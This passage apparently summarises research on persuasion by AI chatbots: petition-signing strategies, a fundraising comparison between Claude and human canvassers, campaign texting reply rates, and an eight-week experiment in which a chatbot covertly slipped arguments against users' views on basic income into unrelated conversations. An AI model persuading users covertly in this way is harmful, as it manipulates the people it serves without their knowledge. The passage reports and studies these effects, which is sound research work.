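| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | +23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated promise | +20.6 pp |
| Issue information | Present new facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause | +16.2 pp |

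The results for the other four strategies fell between those in the last two rows. These strategies appealed to emotion, to the person's self-image as someone who acts, to the regret they might feel later, or to facts about what one person's action achieves.

Using information still increased signing, with about four fifths of the average strategy's effect, so the result shows only that telling a model to focus on facts about the issue gave it no extra advantage. Unlike the election and conspiracy studies, these experiments did not include a model barred from using facts, so they can't show how many signatures would have been lost without them.

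The combined strategy may have succeeded partly because of context tracking, since the model could choose techniques to suit each person as the conversation went on. But the model could also use several techniques on everyone, and the experiment does not separate the effects of tailoring and variety. In *Levers*, a similar mixed prompt was less effective than the information prompt at changing policy opinions.

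### Persuading the unconvinced and mobilizing the sympathetic

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the split with a distinction from political science between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. Someone who already wants more protection for trees may never have got round to signing anything. A model can get her to sign by suggesting that she do it now, without changing her opinion. Someone who dislikes the petition may move from 2 to 4 on a 7-point scale after hearing good evidence, but 4 is only the midpoint, so he probably still won't sign.

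The data fit this account. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Supporters had less room to raise their ratings, which could have explained why their opinions changed less, but the team's check suggested that it did not. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

An experiment on voting also suggests that information alone may do little to change behaviour. Before the November 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to use either an ordinary digital guide or a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions about the measures, but had no clear effect on their reported turnout or vote choices. It was built to inform people rather than persuade them, so the experiment is weak evidence about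 persuasive models.

### Raising money for Save the Children

In the last of their debater studies, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's lead over human persuaders extended to donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm as before, AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a typed conversation with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, while those in the control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

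The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person (interval 16.6 to 26.0). The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (interval 1.5 to 11.6). The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave gave more. Its lead of 14.7 points is well established, but the paper's claim that it was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect was estimated imprecisely.

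The researchers told Claude to use facts about what a donation achieves instead of facts about the cause in general. A model raising money for mosquito nets, for example, might explain how many nets £10 buys rather than how many people catch malaria. This strategy, which was also one of those used in the petition experiments, may have helped. But no other version of the AI raised money in this study, so we can't tell from the result whether such facts work better than other kinds.

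Participants' ratings don't settle the question either. They rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven psychological mechanisms the team asked about, including emotion, regret and commitment. The largest gap was for help in planning how to act, though Claude had been given a different strategy. People who had just decided to donate may have rated their partner highly on everything.

The comparison also favoured the AI in some ways. The researchers used the model that had persuaded best in their earlier studies and did not limit how much or how fast it wrote. Such limits had removed its lead over the champion debaters, and might have done the same here.

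About four and a half months later, the team gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect this time, and the difference between them was 1.4 pp, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. This fading may matter less for actions than for opinions. A fundraiser keeps the money even if the donor's enthusiasm is gone by the following week. A campaign that wants votes would have to persuade people close to election day, or persuade them again.

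### Whether people choose to have the conversation

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk with the AI. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is much harder.

Figures from real campaigns support this. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters, offering to answer questions through an AI assistant. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

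*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a partner at Vector Political, a company that sells such systems, who reported more interest. He or she said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Even at those rates, only 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted have a conversation that long.

With reply rates this low, reaching more people can matter more than being more persuasive. If 10,000 of 1.1 million voters reply and the conversation changes the vote of 5 in every 100, it changes 500 votes. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would add another 500, but raising the reply rate to 5% would add about 2,250. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that this applies generally, because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of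 times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

The cost of reaching people also limits the savings from AI. Simon cites an estimate that, with that cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

People can also raise politics with a chatbot themselves, but they rarely do. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026 were about politics. Only 3% of those conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May. A small share of conversations can still involve many people, because each person uses a chatbot for many things. In a survey reported in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*,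 one in five Americans said they asked ChatGPT about politics.

### Eight weeks of persuasion in passing

A company that runs a chatbot could instruct it to slip political arguments into conversations about other subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Participants first used the researchers' own chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

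Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (interval from about 0 to 0.07), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the conversations in the covert group, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it. The figure would have been higher if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics partway through. Assignment to the covert version increased the share of people who received at least one persuasive mention by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those it reached is

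0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity doesn't fully explain the difference. The covert arguments were also short. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the corresponding estimate was 0.14, though those people were not a random group.

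Participants who used the covert version were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people but lose more users.

The experiment's design could have overstated or understated the chatbot's effect. Velez and colleagues chose a policy on which they expected opinions to move easily and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. But they told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. They measured opinions rather than actions, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot in everyday use could mobilize people who already agree with it.

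### Why hidden effects are hard to rule out

Sceptics such as Linch point out that AI persuasion has had little visible effect outside experiments. That is weak evidence, because campaigns have reasons to hide what they do. Companies that sell AI texting told Javaid that their clients prefer not to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters would react. *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly dismissed using data while relying heavily on digital advertising. It suggests that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not be known until 2027 or later.

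Even when a campaign hides nothing, its effect may not be visible. Taylor won in Wisconsin by a wide margin, but without a comparison group of similar voters who got no texts, nobody can tell how many votes the 10,000 conversations changed.

The basic income experiment did have a comparison group. When Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, covert persuasion shifted the result by an estimated 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The interval includes zero, but a 1-point shift could decide a close election.
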